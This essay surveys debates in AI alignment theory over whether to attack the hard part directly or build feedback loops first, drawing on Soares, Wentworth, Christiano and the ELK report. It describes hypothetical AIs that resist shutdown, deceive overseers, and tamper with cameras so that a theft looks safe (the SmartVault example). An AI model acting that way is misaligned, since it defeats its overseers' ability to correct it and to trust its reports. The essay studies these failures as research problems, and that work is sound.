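# Tackling the hard part versus building feedback loops in alignment theory

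## Alignment theory, feedback and the question in dispute

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people want, and that keep doing it as they become more capable. The problem already arises with chatbots, but the theorists who argue over how to study it are mostly concerned with the harder case of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do more or less any intellectual work a person can do, and superintelligence, which would far outdo people. No one can yet test a solution on a superintelligence, and a wrong solution might leave no chance of a second attempt. Theorists therefore get two opposed pieces of advice. On the hard-part-first view, a researcher should identify the difficulty that every adequate solution must overcome and work on it directly, even with no ready way to measure progress. On the feedback-first view, a researcher should first secure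 a way to find out when an idea is wrong, and choose problems accordingly.

Alignment is difficult partly because engineers train a modern AI system on examples and rewards, keeping what scores well, rather than writing its behavior line by line. A large network that scores well in training may still act badly elsewhere. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several ways this can happen. The situations the system meets in use may differ from those in training, or an adversary may write a prompt designed to bring out its worst behavior. The reward may measure the wrong thing, and human overseers may miss errors. Training may also produce a "hidden optimizer", a part of the system that pursues a goal nobody chose.

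Conceptual alignment research is the study of what alignment requires and how it could fail, mainly through argument, definition and mathematics. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021), Adam Shimi included in it both clarifying ideas such as deception, abstraction and power-seeking and searching for solutions to the problems those ideas reveal. Applied research, in Shimi's division, tests the ideas by experiment and adapts existing fields such as reinforcement learning (training by reward).

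Some of the conceptual questions matter to engineering even though they sound remote from it. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth asks what it means for a chunk of the world to do optimization, how an agent can model a world bigger than itself, and how abstraction works. Anyone searching a network for a hidden optimizer needs a definition of optimization that applies inside the network to know what would count as finding one.

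Questions like Wentworth's belong to agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, goals and reasoning are. Its results are meant to hold for any powerful AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley started much of this research. Prosaic alignment assumes that powerful AI will come from methods much like today's machine learning. In a reply to Shimi, Rob Bensinger of MIRI warned against equating agent foundations with theory and prosaic alignment with experiment. He argued that whether research concerns present-day or novel kinds of AI is a separate question from whether it happens at a whiteboard or in code. For example, a theorist can reason on paper about language models, and a programmer can run experiments on designs that no company uses.

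Researchers often call the field pre-paradigmatic, a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. They mean that it has no agreed problems, methods or standards of success. The researcher TsviBT writes in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* (2025) that no one is remotely close to knowing how to go about finding a solution. In agent foundations, according to the introductory page *Deconfusion*, researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable and have provable properties, but they have not managed to define them.

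Even people who do this work dispute the label "pre-paradigmatic". In *We are confused about agency*, an agent foundations researcher points to the large literature on agents in statistics, economics, decision theory and computer science, and finds it hard to call this knowledge pre-paradigmatic. One commenter answered that a paradigm does exist, the theory of agents that maximize expected utility, and that its anomalies suggest there is a better one to be found. When another commenter pressed the point, the researcher agreed that people lack the concepts needed to align an AI, but distinguished this from being confused about agency in general. The label seems safer in this narrower sense, because alignment theorists can borrow plenty of good mathematics but have no agreed way to tell whether it solves their problem.

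### Experiment, proof and criticism

A feedback loop is a cycle in which someone tests an idea, sees where it fails and revises it. Alignment theorists can get this feedback from experiments, formal proofs and other people's criticism.

A theorist may suspect that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. Lauro Langosco and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 with a simple video game in which an agent earned its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It could still play the game skilfully, but it pursued the wrong goal. Experiments like this are valuable because the results can surprise the people who run them. However, this one does not show how far its result applies to much more capable systems.

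Researchers can prove some claims about AI without running a machine. One example concerns the old worry that an AI with almost any goal would resist shutdown, since it can achieve little once it is off. Suppose a toy agent can either switch off, which leads to one fixed outcome, or stay on, which lets it pick any of three others. If the four outcomes have different values, there are 24 ways to rank them, and in 18 of these the best outcome requires staying on. An agent that always picks the best outcome will therefore stay on for three quarters of the possible goals. Alex Turner and colleagues proved much more general theorems of this sort for environments with suitable symmetries.

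The proof shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether they fit real AI systems. People do not choose goals for these systems by shuffling values at random, and training may not produce an agent that always finds the best outcome.

Criticism can expose a gap between a formal definition and the concept it is meant to capture. In 2022 Andrew Critch wrote a series of posts on "boundaries" as a basic notion for describing agents. He began with everyday cases, such as whether an employee can keep work from spilling into private life, and later offered a formal version based on Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside, so that once the blanket's state is known, learning about the inside gives no further information about the outside. In *Agent Foundations Reminds Me of Continental Philosophy* (2026), IanWS, a writer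 on the forum LessWrong, liked the original idea but objected to the formal version, worrying that the mathematics gives unjustified precision to something inherently approximate. Proving theorems about Markov blankets could not have led to this objection, because the theorems might all be true of blankets and still miss what people mean by boundaries.

Criticism is also the weakest of these checks, since the parties need not agree and critics may share the mistake. Some researchers make it more systematic. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, examines a proposal by looking for a case that would break it. Much of the other criticism appears in comment threads on LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, partly because machine-learning conferences, as Shimi noted, almost never publish conceptual work. IanWS complains that readers struggle to tell loose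 speculation from finished research on these sites.

Some theorists do no experiments. Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, wrote in *Agent foundations* (2025) that he reads mathematics, thinks and tries to prove theorems. The closest he comes to an experiment is looking for earlier papers or trying out his ideas on other researchers. He argues that powerful agents do not exist yet and that current models do not display what he wants to understand. An anonymous reader replied to the post that only experiments show whether a piece of mathematics corresponds to anything real.

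A field that relies on proof and criticism can end up neither succeeding nor being refuted. Fernand0, another LessWrong writer, describes agent foundations this way in *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, a draft under revision. None of the field's progress makes its goal feel closer, yet nobody has a principled argument that the goal is out of reach, so people who leave have failed at it without refuting it. This is a fair description of the effects of missing feedback, which leaves skeptics without a decisive result too.

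### The streetlight and Hamming's question

A common accusation in this debate is "streetlighting", which means working on a problem because progress on it is easy to make or see, even though nobody needs the solution. The term comes from an old joke in which a policeman helps a drunk look for his keys under a streetlight, then learns that the drunk lost them in the park and is searching here because the light is better. Wentworth opened *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) with the joke and accused most of the field of streetlighting. A reviewer of the post replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritization by tractability.

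The joke is a little unfair to its targets. The drunk knows where he lost his keys, but alignment researchers disagree about where the solution lies, and someone who doesn't know has a decent reason to start where they can see. Noam Chomsky used the same story to describe how science ordinarily works, adding that science has no other choice. Another option is to bring a light to the park. A commenter on IanWS's essay would rather people spent decades inventing a flashlight that sees through walls than mapped everything under the street lamps. A feedback-first researcher could accept this comparison and ask how the inventor will know when the flashlight works.

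The other stock reference is to Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs. In his 1986 talk "You and Your Research", he described asking the chemists he ate lunch with what the important problems in their field were. Some time later he asked which important problems they were working on, and eventually he asked why they were doing their work if it was not important and would not lead to anything important. The question caught on among people interested in alignment. The Center for Applied Rationality, a workshop organization in California, built a weekend around it, as described in *The Hamming Question*. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), Wentworth gave "Tackle the Hamming Problems" as the most important advice for new researchers.

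Hamming counted a problem as important only if "you have a reasonable attack", a condition that people who borrow his question sometimes drop. He and his colleagues at Bell Labs did not work on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because nobody had a way to attack them, though success at any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any sum of money. He complained that the average scientist spends nearly all his time on problems he believes are unimportant and will lead to nothing important.

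The talk's question favors going to the hard part, while its condition favors asking first whether there is any way to make progress on it. Taken strictly, the condition implies that if no existing approach to alignment counts as a reasonable attack, alignment is not an important problem, however much is at stake. I doubt that anyone in this debate would accept that, and there is a good reason not to. Unlike antigravity, alignment may not be able to wait until somebody has an idea, if companies build very powerful AI regardless. The search for an attack then becomes part of the work.

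### The debate since 2021

By Shimi's account, MIRI was pretty much the whole field when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and conceptual work dominated. By August 2021, when Shimi called for conceptual and applied research to stop competing, applied work had far more researchers, publications and prestige. That November Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued in public over how suddenly AI would advance. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect disaster, and Christiano answered with a list of agreements and disagreements. The following month Wentworth published his principles, and MIRI's Nate Soares published an essay on how various research plans miss the hard part. In December 2024 Wentworth wrote a postmortem declaring the hope of a maturing field basically dead. TsviBT published advice in November 2025 for people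 who want to work on the core problems, and in 2026 IanWS compared agent foundations to the more obscure kind of French philosophy but denied wanting to reject the field.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, named the two camps in a review of Christiano's 2022 reply. "Prosers", after prosaic alignment, tend to be more optimistic, to expect gradual progress in AI, and to value experiments that reproduce a problem in the lab so that researchers can iterate on the design. "Poets" tend to be more pessimistic, to expect sudden jumps, and to want problems solved in theory before they appear in real systems. Kosoy treats Christiano as the typical Proser and Yudkowsky as the typical Poet, and counts herself among the Poets. She adds that few people are purists, and almost nobody thinks that either experiments or theory are worthless.

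Her axis groups opinions that people do not always hold together. Someone who expects sudden jumps in AI, for example, might want experiments more urgently for that reason. Yudkowsky rejected the label. He does not think that either paper solutions or tinkering with weak, safe systems will work, and he wants humanity to back off and augment human intelligence before it tries again. TsviBT also ranks stopping the advance of AI and making people smarter above alignment research. So two of the best-known advocates of confronting the hard part have little confidence that theorists will solve it in time.

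The remaining dispute is over how many researchers should do each kind of work and what a single researcher should do next. Wentworth wants researchers to go to the hard part, but *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* also tells them to operationalize, or turn vague concepts into definitions exact enough to prove or test something about, and warns that people who never do so miss most of the value. IanWS, on the other side, accepts that theory need not be strictly empirical and mainly asks theorists to state their assumptions. The order of work can still differ. In studying the hidden optimizer, one researcher will keep asking what a goal inside a network is until a definition survives every objection, and only then look for such a goal. Another will plant a goal in a small network, try to detect it, and use the failures to refine the definition.

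The two approaches may lead to the same work. They differ when the problem that seems central gives researchers no way to check their progress, and only less central problems do. *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis* describes the risk that research is too concrete for its findings to carry over to AGI in time, and the opposite risk that it is too abstract to connect with practice in time. The right balance depends on how a researcher expects AI to go wrong, so two researchers can disagree about whether the same project is too abstract or too concrete.

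## What each side means by the hard part

The advice to tackle the hard part directly helps only people who know which part is hard. Researchers disagree about that, and their disagreement doesn't follow the division between the camps. Some who put their hopes in machine-learning experiments have their own view of what the hard part is, and they complain, much as Wentworth does about his, that hardly anyone is working on it.

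### The sharp left turn

In one of the most detailed accounts of the hard part, Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in June 2022 that working out how to aim an AGI at anything at all looked harder to him than working out where to aim it. He argued that an AI's capabilities generalize further than its alignment, meaning its skills carry over to unfamiliar situations but its good behavior does not.

Soares expects that some team will eventually train an AI that becomes very good at things far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, without practicing its most impressive feats. (Humans reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.) He calls this jump the "sharp left turn". He has in mind something like the difference between humans and chimpanzees, and the jump need not involve an AI rewriting its own code. He predicts that any alignment the developers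 achieved beforehand will turn out to be shallow.

His central analogy is evolution. Natural selection favored those of our ancestors who passed on the most genes, including through their relatives. It gave them hunger and a liking for sex, which led them to pass on their genes well enough at the time. When their descendants became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as a goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without conceiving.

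One case from biology cannot show that the same thing will happen to AI by default, so Soares adds an argument about what training teaches. Very different tasks all reward the same habits of accurate and useful thinking because they share one logical structure, much as all sums follow the same laws of arithmetic. A system under pressure to become competent therefore tends to develop those habits. But good thinking can serve any goal, and nothing similar draws the system's goal toward what the developers wanted.

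Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in video games and simulated worlds. The AI pursues goals that its operators describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from the game, doesn't strip-mine in Minecraft and answers moral dilemmas well. The company concludes that alignment was easy. After the sharp left turn, the AI's training against wishful thinking still works, because accurate beliefs are useful for any goal, but its training to accept shutdown fails, because shutdown interferes with nearly any goal.

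Critics of the analogy reply that nobody was trying to prevent this failure during evolution, whereas developers can look for situations where the goal they want and its likely substitutes would lead to different behavior, and train on those. Soares grants that people who foresee the problem have a better chance of avoiding it than natural selection had.

In July 2022 Soares responded to another objection, which he attributed, perhaps imperfectly, to the researcher Vivek Hebbar. The objection was that every training step that makes an AI more able also gives it information about what its developers value, so ability and alignment should grow together. Soares answered that much of the new ability will come from somewhere other than training, just as much of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than their genes. His definition depends heavily on this answer, because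 developers have a chance to correct the goal with each gain their own training produces, but may not have one when an AI gains ability from its own discoveries and notes.

In the same essay, Soares considered whether each of the other researchers' plans would keep an AI aimed at a target through the turn. One benchmark is building an AGI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond and keeps doing so after its abilities take off. Diamond is a fairly easy target because it is just carbon atoms in a particular lattice. A plan to train truthful AI needs the same ability to aim an AI, plus a definition of truth, which involves the listeners' mental states. Soares therefore thinks the plan assumes a solution to the hard part.

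He has a higher opinion of Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the hypothesis that the structure of the world leads very different minds to the same concepts. He doubts the hypothesis, but if it were true, it would help people find a concept inside an alien mind and keep track of it as that mind changes.

### Recurring obstacles and the size of minds

In his principles for new researchers, Wentworth describes the hard parts as the constraints that people run into over and over and have no idea how to solve. He mostly means understanding agency in general and understanding what goes on inside trained networks. He finds these constraints by watching proposals fail, so bad ideas are useful, but only until a researcher can recognize the constraints. Shimi suggested learning human values as another hard part that many people avoid. Wentworth agreed but found it more debatable.

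A list made this way depends on which proposals people have tried and on who interprets the failures. Another reader objected that the forum also avoids picking some actual human values and encoding them in software for future AI. Wentworth accuses researchers of leaving the hard parts to some future AI, and this reader thought the accusation applied here too. A third reader could not see what good the encoding would do.

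TsviBT thinks alignment is exceptionally hard because minds are big, complex and interdependent, and have aspects that people do not yet know how to think about. Researchers have to study minds at that level, TsviBT argues, because those who stick to questions with tidy experimental or mathematical answers will be doing ordinary science, which is great but too slow. In TsviBT's view, there has been almost no serious investigation of basic questions such as what values are. These questions are also "illegible", meaning it is hard to show other people what the problem is, so they attract little funding and few research positions.

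TsviBT compares the task to reaching the moon starting from ancient Greek technology. In this analogy, most current alignment research is like drawing nicer sketches of the moon as seen with the naked eye. Some work on the insides of networks is like learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to telescopes. Most agent foundations research is like mathematicians playing around, which does build toward calculus, but very slowly. Nobody yet knows what would solve the problem within fifty years. TsviBT admits the analogy is tacky, but it shows how much people who favor tackling the hard part first can disagree, since by this definition most agent foundations research is not a direct attack on the hard part either.

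### Work that people cannot judge

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, complained in 2023 that barely anyone was tackling the core difficulty, by which he meant supervision. Developers align models by having people rate the models' answers, and people cannot reliably rate work they do not understand.

Suppose a future model, GPT-7 in his example, proposes hundreds of thousands of lines of code for a new kind of AI and says it has also worked out how to align that AI. GPT-7's developers cannot check the solution. They could ask the model whether the solution will work, but they cannot tell whether its answer is honest.

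Aschenbrenner agreed with Soares that the main difficulty is getting an AI to do what its operator says, rather than choosing the right values for it. But he regarded this as a machine-learning problem and was skeptical that abstract work on decision theory would help. He wanted researchers to think carefully about which methods might still work when human supervision fails, then test them on existing models. He liked, for example, a technique that needs no human labels to detect whether a model is being honest.

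Christiano starts with AIs that strategically deceive people and resist their attempts to correct them, which he calls egregiously misaligned. He wants a training method that avoids producing such an AI even in the worst case. He rejects a method if anyone can tell a plausible story in which it produces one, however unlikely the story is. The method must also be competitive, which roughly means developers would not give up much by using it.

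He sets such a high bar because most safety techniques depend on facts nobody yet knows, such as how networks generalize and how they change as they grow. A method that worked in the worst case would work whatever those facts turned out to be. In 2021 he estimated a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding one that appeared to work.

Christiano begins *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) by agreeing that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, so his choice of problem does not come from thinking the danger is mild.

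### Eliciting latent knowledge

The best worked-out example of this approach is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents it through a story about a vault.

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. People do not know how to operate the machinery, so they train an AI to do it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI learns to predict those ratings. It then searches for actions that lead to a highly rated video.

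Some sequences of actions keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The two videos can look the same and get the same rating, so the search may well choose tampering.

Ordinary feedback fails here because developers correct an AI when its results look bad, and falsified evidence makes this AI's results look good. More ratings of the same kind will not help, and may reward better falsification. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that they would stop a sufficiently sophisticated plan. They also dislike adding ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. The failure is limited to tampering that people cannot detect. If a weak AI tampers clumsily, people notice and give it a low rating.

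The problem can be solved in principle, because a predictor that gets the video right must in some sense represent the fact that someone will tamper with the camera, which is part of its latent knowledge. The researchers propose adding a "reporter" that uses the predictor's internal workings to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They would train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people are confident of the right answers, and hope that it stays honest in hard ones.

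Two very different reporters would pass this training. Let *z* be the predictor's internal picture of the situation, and *v* the video and the actions, which are all that a person sees. The "direct translator" computes its answer from *z*. For instance, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and converts it into a human category such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The "human simulator" computes its answer from *v* by working out what a person who saw *v* would believe.

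The honest reporter and the simulator give the same answers on the easy cases, because people get those cases right. Both reporters therefore have the same training error, and nothing in the data favors the honest one. If people mislabel some cases, the simulator has the lower training error, because it copies their mistakes.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds that distinguish the two reporters. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has stolen it and hacked the camera to show identical images. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both worlds, whereas a direct translator could tell them apart. Training on such pairs would rule out the human simulator if people could label them correctly, but people cannot see the tampering. Showing some sensor readings only to the human labelers may not help either, since Christiano worries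 that the simulator will learn to predict them. *ARC's first technical report* identifies the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

Soares does not think that ELK addresses what he considers the hard part. He compares the reporter to a brain scanner that works on every animal up to the primates and is then used on one that has invented language and topology. After a sharp left turn, the reporter might be unable to interpret the AI's new concepts. If it could interpret them, it would have to be a very capable system itself, and someone would have to keep it honest through its own left turn. This is a serious objection for anyone who expects such a turn, but ELK is still a real problem that could arise under gradual progress.

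### Whether MIRI's hard part has moved

Some people don't accept MIRI's current view of where the hard part lies. Ben Garfinkel, an Oxford researcher who supports the growth of AI safety work, argued in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* that the classic arguments for AI risk had received too little scrutiny, given the money and careers that depended on them. Critics later made a more specific complaint based on language models.

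In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI once treated two problems as hard and that one of them, value specification, had turned out easier than expected. Value specification means producing an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. Getting an AI to care about that function is a separate problem. Barnett did not claim that MIRI thought an AI would fail to understand human values.

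Several texts supported Barnett. Yudkowsky wrote a parable about someone who wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, a wish that a genie could grant by throwing her out. In a 2017 talk, Soares described how Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom floods a room after Mickey tells it to fill a cauldron, and he called the story a fairly realistic picture of AI. In 2016 he had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Yet GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Barnett was writing, usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers about right and wrong. Barnett concluded that developers would soon be able to use such a model as an adequate value function just by asking it questions.

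Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what humans would approve of. He said the complexity of human values mattered because all of it had to get into the AI's preferences, which is harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared GPT-4's success to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might use them, but the lack of them isn't what prevents anyone from building it. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was refuting a claim that Barnett had explicitly said he was not making.

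Soares instead replied that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does is not enough, because the hard part of specifying values is singling out concepts that stay good when a very powerful system optimizes for them. One reader suggested that Barnett used "human values" to mean roughly what people say when asked, while MIRI used it to mean what people would conclude after idealized reflection.

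Barnett has the better case on the narrow historical question, because MIRI's own documents did present value specification as an unsolved problem. But MIRI also warned in a 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, that an AI clever enough to work out its designers' goals would not necessarily pursue them, so it had drawn that distinction before GPT-4 appeared. Bensinger conceded the smaller point that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early. A year later, Barnett stood by his argument but regretted careless wording that had made it easy to misread.

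A feedback-first researcher can fairly take some encouragement from this, because a difficulty that theorists had worried about for years shrank as a by-product of engineering. A version of the SmartVault problem remains. A language model that judges outcomes from a description or a video can give excellent answers when the evidence is genuine and still approve a plan that falsifies the evidence.

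An AI may also not need all human values to be safe. Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that the most important motives are those that lead an AI to reject options to go rogue. These motives need not closely resemble human ones, and the AI need not care about the same long-term outcomes as people. If he is right, MIRI's idealized values are more than safety requires, though developers would still have to instill the narrower motives and make them last.

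### When a problem looks solvable

Wentworth's definition comes with a rule of thumb: if a problem seems pretty solvable, it is probably not a hard part. This makes some sense, because people have worked on alignment for years, and a newcomer is unlikely to see how to remove an obstacle that no proposal has overcome. The rule can keep a researcher from mistaking a manageable side issue for the main one.

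The rule causes trouble when someone applies it to results. Suppose a researcher solves a problem that used to be on everyone's list. Since the problem was solvable, by the rule it was probably never a hard part, and the real one must be among the problems that remain. Someone could keep reasoning this way no matter how many problems researchers solved.

A similar risk appears in a discussion where Yudkowsky told Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, that people who find alignment fairly easy often have a particular method in mind and are missing a foundational difficulty. He may be right about many of them, but their optimism is not evidence of that. He still has to name the difficulty and show that the method fails on it.

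Soares considered the charge that his view is unfalsifiable. He said in advance that a language model answering moral questions as well as it answers other questions would not move him much. He also said that a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, as might an AI that passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn. He could not describe those levels but hoped he would know them when he saw them. Naming the evidence beforehand is good practice, but a skeptic cannot check much if the levels are left undescribed.

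Part of the problem is that Wentworth's rule conflates difficulty with necessity. A hard part must be both difficult and necessary to any adequate solution, but whether a problem looks solvable is evidence only about its difficulty. Christiano and colleagues call ELK a core difficulty, yet they saw little reason to think it was insurmountable. Soares believes that humanity could solve his hard part through ordinary science if enough people tried. Wentworth accepted a reader's better definition of the hard part as the necessary steps that are least likely to happen without extra effort.

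Researchers can test whether a problem has to be solved without relying on how hard it looks. They can take a complete proposal for safe AI, suppose that nobody ever solves the problem, and see whether the proposal still works. The engineer Eric Drexler, for example, suggests dividing AI into separate narrow services, none of which pursues goals of its own. If that were enough to keep the world safe, nobody would have to align an AI through a sharp left turn. Soares objects that the services would either be too weak to matter or contain an AGI after all.

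It also helps to suppose that one part of the problem has been solved perfectly, and then look at what still fails. Yudkowsky does this for value specification, and says that a black box that judged outcomes perfectly might simplify some approaches, but they would still fail because nobody knows how to point an AI at anything. In the SmartVault, by contrast, a reporter that always gave true answers would let people reject every plan that tampers with the camera. TsviBT advises beginners to practice on full proposals, partly because someone who examines only components will not learn to spot "shell games", in which the difficulty moves from one part of a plan to another.

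A proof would be stronger evidence. Shimi pointed to complexity theory, the mathematical study of how hard problems are for computers. A famous question in the field is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Theorists proved that no argument treating algorithms purely as black boxes can settle it, so researchers knew they had to look inside the algorithms. Nobody in this dispute offers a comparable theorem about the sharp left turn or the size of minds.

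A claim that a problem is necessary stays provisional as long as someone might find a way around it. One of Wentworth's readers observed that machine learning is itself a way around a hard part, since engineers can train a network to do a task that they do not understand. Meanwhile, researchers who define the hard part differently do quite different work.

| Researcher | The hard part | Recommended research |
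|---|---|---|
| Soares | Capabilities generalize further than alignment | Ways to keep an AI aimed at a chosen concept through a sudden gain in ability |
| Wentworth | Constraints that defeat proposal after proposal, chiefly agency and the insides of networks | Exact definitions of agency and abstraction that apply inside trained networks |
| TsviBT | The size and strangeness of minds | Long study of basic questions such as what values are, with repeated attempts to break full proposals |
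| Aschenbrenner | Supervising AI whose work people cannot judge | Methods that might outlast human supervision, with tests on current models |
| Christiano and colleagues | Deliberate deception in the worst case, with ELK as a central problem | Training methods for which nobody can find a plausible story of failure |

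## The case for going straight at the hard part

Wentworth argues for starting with the hard part because he expects attempts to avoid it to fail, leaving researchers no closer to solving it after several years of work. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, he writes that looking for clever ways to avoid hard things is by far the most common mistake he sees among alignment researchers.

Wentworth lists the detours he sees most often. Some researchers plan to hand the hard part to a future AI and "just" align that AI first. Others argue the hard part would take too long and continue with plans that ignore it. Still others go into recruiting and organizing, hoping someone else will solve it. He admits these are not the most charitable descriptions.

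He also uses the argument to explain why alignment research mostly fails to build on itself. If each project avoids the same obstacle in its own way, later projects can reuse little of its work. That is plausible, though a field with no agreed standard of success would struggle to accumulate results even if everyone worked on the hard part.

The argument holds only if the detours fail, and Wentworth more or less assumes they do. He says a few naive ideas are worth trying on a new problem in case it is easy, but that alignment is past that stage. One of his readers thought any realistic solution would have to be some kind of "cheat", a method that works without solving each subproblem separately, but agreed that people looking for a cheat need to know roughly where the hard parts are, since otherwise they cannot tell what it has to get past.

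The same reader gave an example in which the more ambitious problem is the easier one. Adding the numbers from 1 to 99 in order takes nearly a hundred steps. Someone who asks instead how to add any evenly spaced series may notice that the numbers pair off, 1 with 99, 2 with 98 and so on. That makes 49 pairs worth 100 each, with 50 left over, so the answer is 4,950. The same method works for other evenly spaced series. A researcher who studies agency in general, rather than one badly behaved chatbot, hopes the general problem will likewise prove easier. The reader also quotes the mathematician George Pólya, who added the condition that the ambitious plan needs some vision of what lies beyond the immediate problem.

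Wentworth's other principles are about how to work on a hard part after choosing it. A project should begin with an intuitive story about what the researcher is looking for. In his example, a network contains two modules, each with a lot going on inside but only a narrow connection between them. There should then be many ways to rearrange the inside of one module without changing what the network does. If so, modular networks should keep performing well under many settings of their internal numbers. The story is too vague to test directly and may be wrong, but it gives the search a direction. Without such a story, he thinks, people end up cataloguing useless patterns.

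Readers objected to this story in the comments. One pointed out that a network with no separate parts is one big module, so by the same reasoning it has plenty of freedom too. Another added that two modules might leave less freedom than one, because the network has to produce particular behavior in two places. Readers made these objections in a few sentences and without an experiment, which is a good reason to state the story early.

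Wentworth also wants researchers to discover a network's ontology, meaning the basic units for describing it, without assuming one in advance. Some methods analyze the graph of a network's computations and others analyze directions in the space of its internal activity, and each will typically miss structure that the other would find. He suggests, for example, changing a single recognizable thing in the environment and seeing what changes inside the trained network. Looking inside a network also gives researchers far more data than watching its behavior does. So Wentworth wants plenty of feedback too, but he objects to choosing problems based on what feedback is available.

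Shimi agreed with most of this but asked what happens if the hard part is impossible. He suggested that researchers could then try to prove this. He noted that in theoretical computer science, such a proof often just means that people need to reframe the problem a bit.

Yudkowsky is pessimistic about alignment, but in *AGI Ruin* he says that human science and engineering could solve every difficulty he discusses if they had a hundred years. He compares the situation to the history of neural networks, most of which used a complicated and fragile function called the sigmoid for decades, until researchers discovered that a very simple one, which replaces negative numbers with zero, works much better. He fears that people will still be using the equivalent of sigmoids on the first critical try, the first use of an AI so powerful that nobody could undo a failure of alignment. If the comparison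 is right, a hard part can have a simple solution, but people may have to try many things to find it.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

Few people follow this advice, which is odd if it is so good. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth offered two explanations for streetlighting, and the first doesn't assume that anyone is foolish.

Alice and Bob are new researchers. Alice spends a few months on ELK, comes to understand why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob spends his few months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge who is right. He produces small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he is making progress on something, but they can hardly measure whether it matters to humanity's survival. As people like Alice leave,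 the researchers who remain in alignment theory are increasingly people like Bob.

Wentworth thinks companies choose their safety strategies in a similar way. An executive who wants to win the race to AGI hears one thinker argue that alignment is far too difficult to combine with racing, and another whose views might permit racing if read loosely. The company adopts the second view because it is more convenient, then changes it to make it even more so.

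As Wentworth himself says, selection would fill a field with easy problems whether or not they were the right ones to work on. One reviewer of the post cited researcher Leo Gao's observation that in many fields most work is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway. The reviewer thought that expecting more of alignment set a very high standard.

Selection also takes time, and Wentworth thinks newcomers drift toward easy problems from the start. His example is Carol, who is reading about ELK when she notices that sensor tampering can defeat ordinary feedback. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve ELK without relying on accurate sensor feedback. By Wentworth's account, she is thinking about the core of the problem for the first time. She sees nowhere to begin, and within seconds she flinches and turns back to something easier.

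Carol comes up with her reasons afterwards. She may add a simplifying assumption and say the problem is impossible without it. She may say that an easier version is still useful, or that her work will help align near-term AIs, which can then solve the rest. Most often she doesn't think about it, because the people around her treat her work as useful. Wentworth sees little point in refuting any of these reasons, since she will quickly find another.

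This makes his account hard to argue with but weak as evidence. One reviewer dismissed it as "armchair psychologizing", which is fair. Carol's reasons may be good even if she thought of them late, and mathematicians often make progress by adding an assumption. One could just as easily invent a Dave, who dreads seeing his ideas fail and so sticks to questions where no experiment could prove him wrong. Neither story shows whose problem matters. Wentworth doesn't try to show that in this post. He assumes that most of the field is streetlighting and refers doubters to other essays.

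Another of Wentworth's reviewers raised a more important objection, about tractability. Suppose solving a central problem is worth 100 units, and a year of work has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving it. Solving a side problem is worth 5 units, and a year of work has a 1 in 10 chance of solving it. A year spent on the side problem then has the higher expected value, 0.5 units against 0.1.

Wentworth would deny that the side problem is worth 5. If it isn't a bottleneck, solving it wouldn't make people any less likely to lose control of a superintelligence, so it isn't worth choosing just because it's easy. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the value of solving the easier problem.

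As a warning, one critic cited some researchers in language processing who used to insist that neural networks were learning only surface patterns and missing the true essence of language. By their standards, the people training networks were ignoring the hard part, yet those networks led to today's language models. But a commenter who valued research on current models argued that it already attracts so many people that an additional researcher would do more good on the foundations. This seems a better reason for some people to work on the hard part than Carol's flinch, because it can hold even if other researchers aren't fooling themselves.

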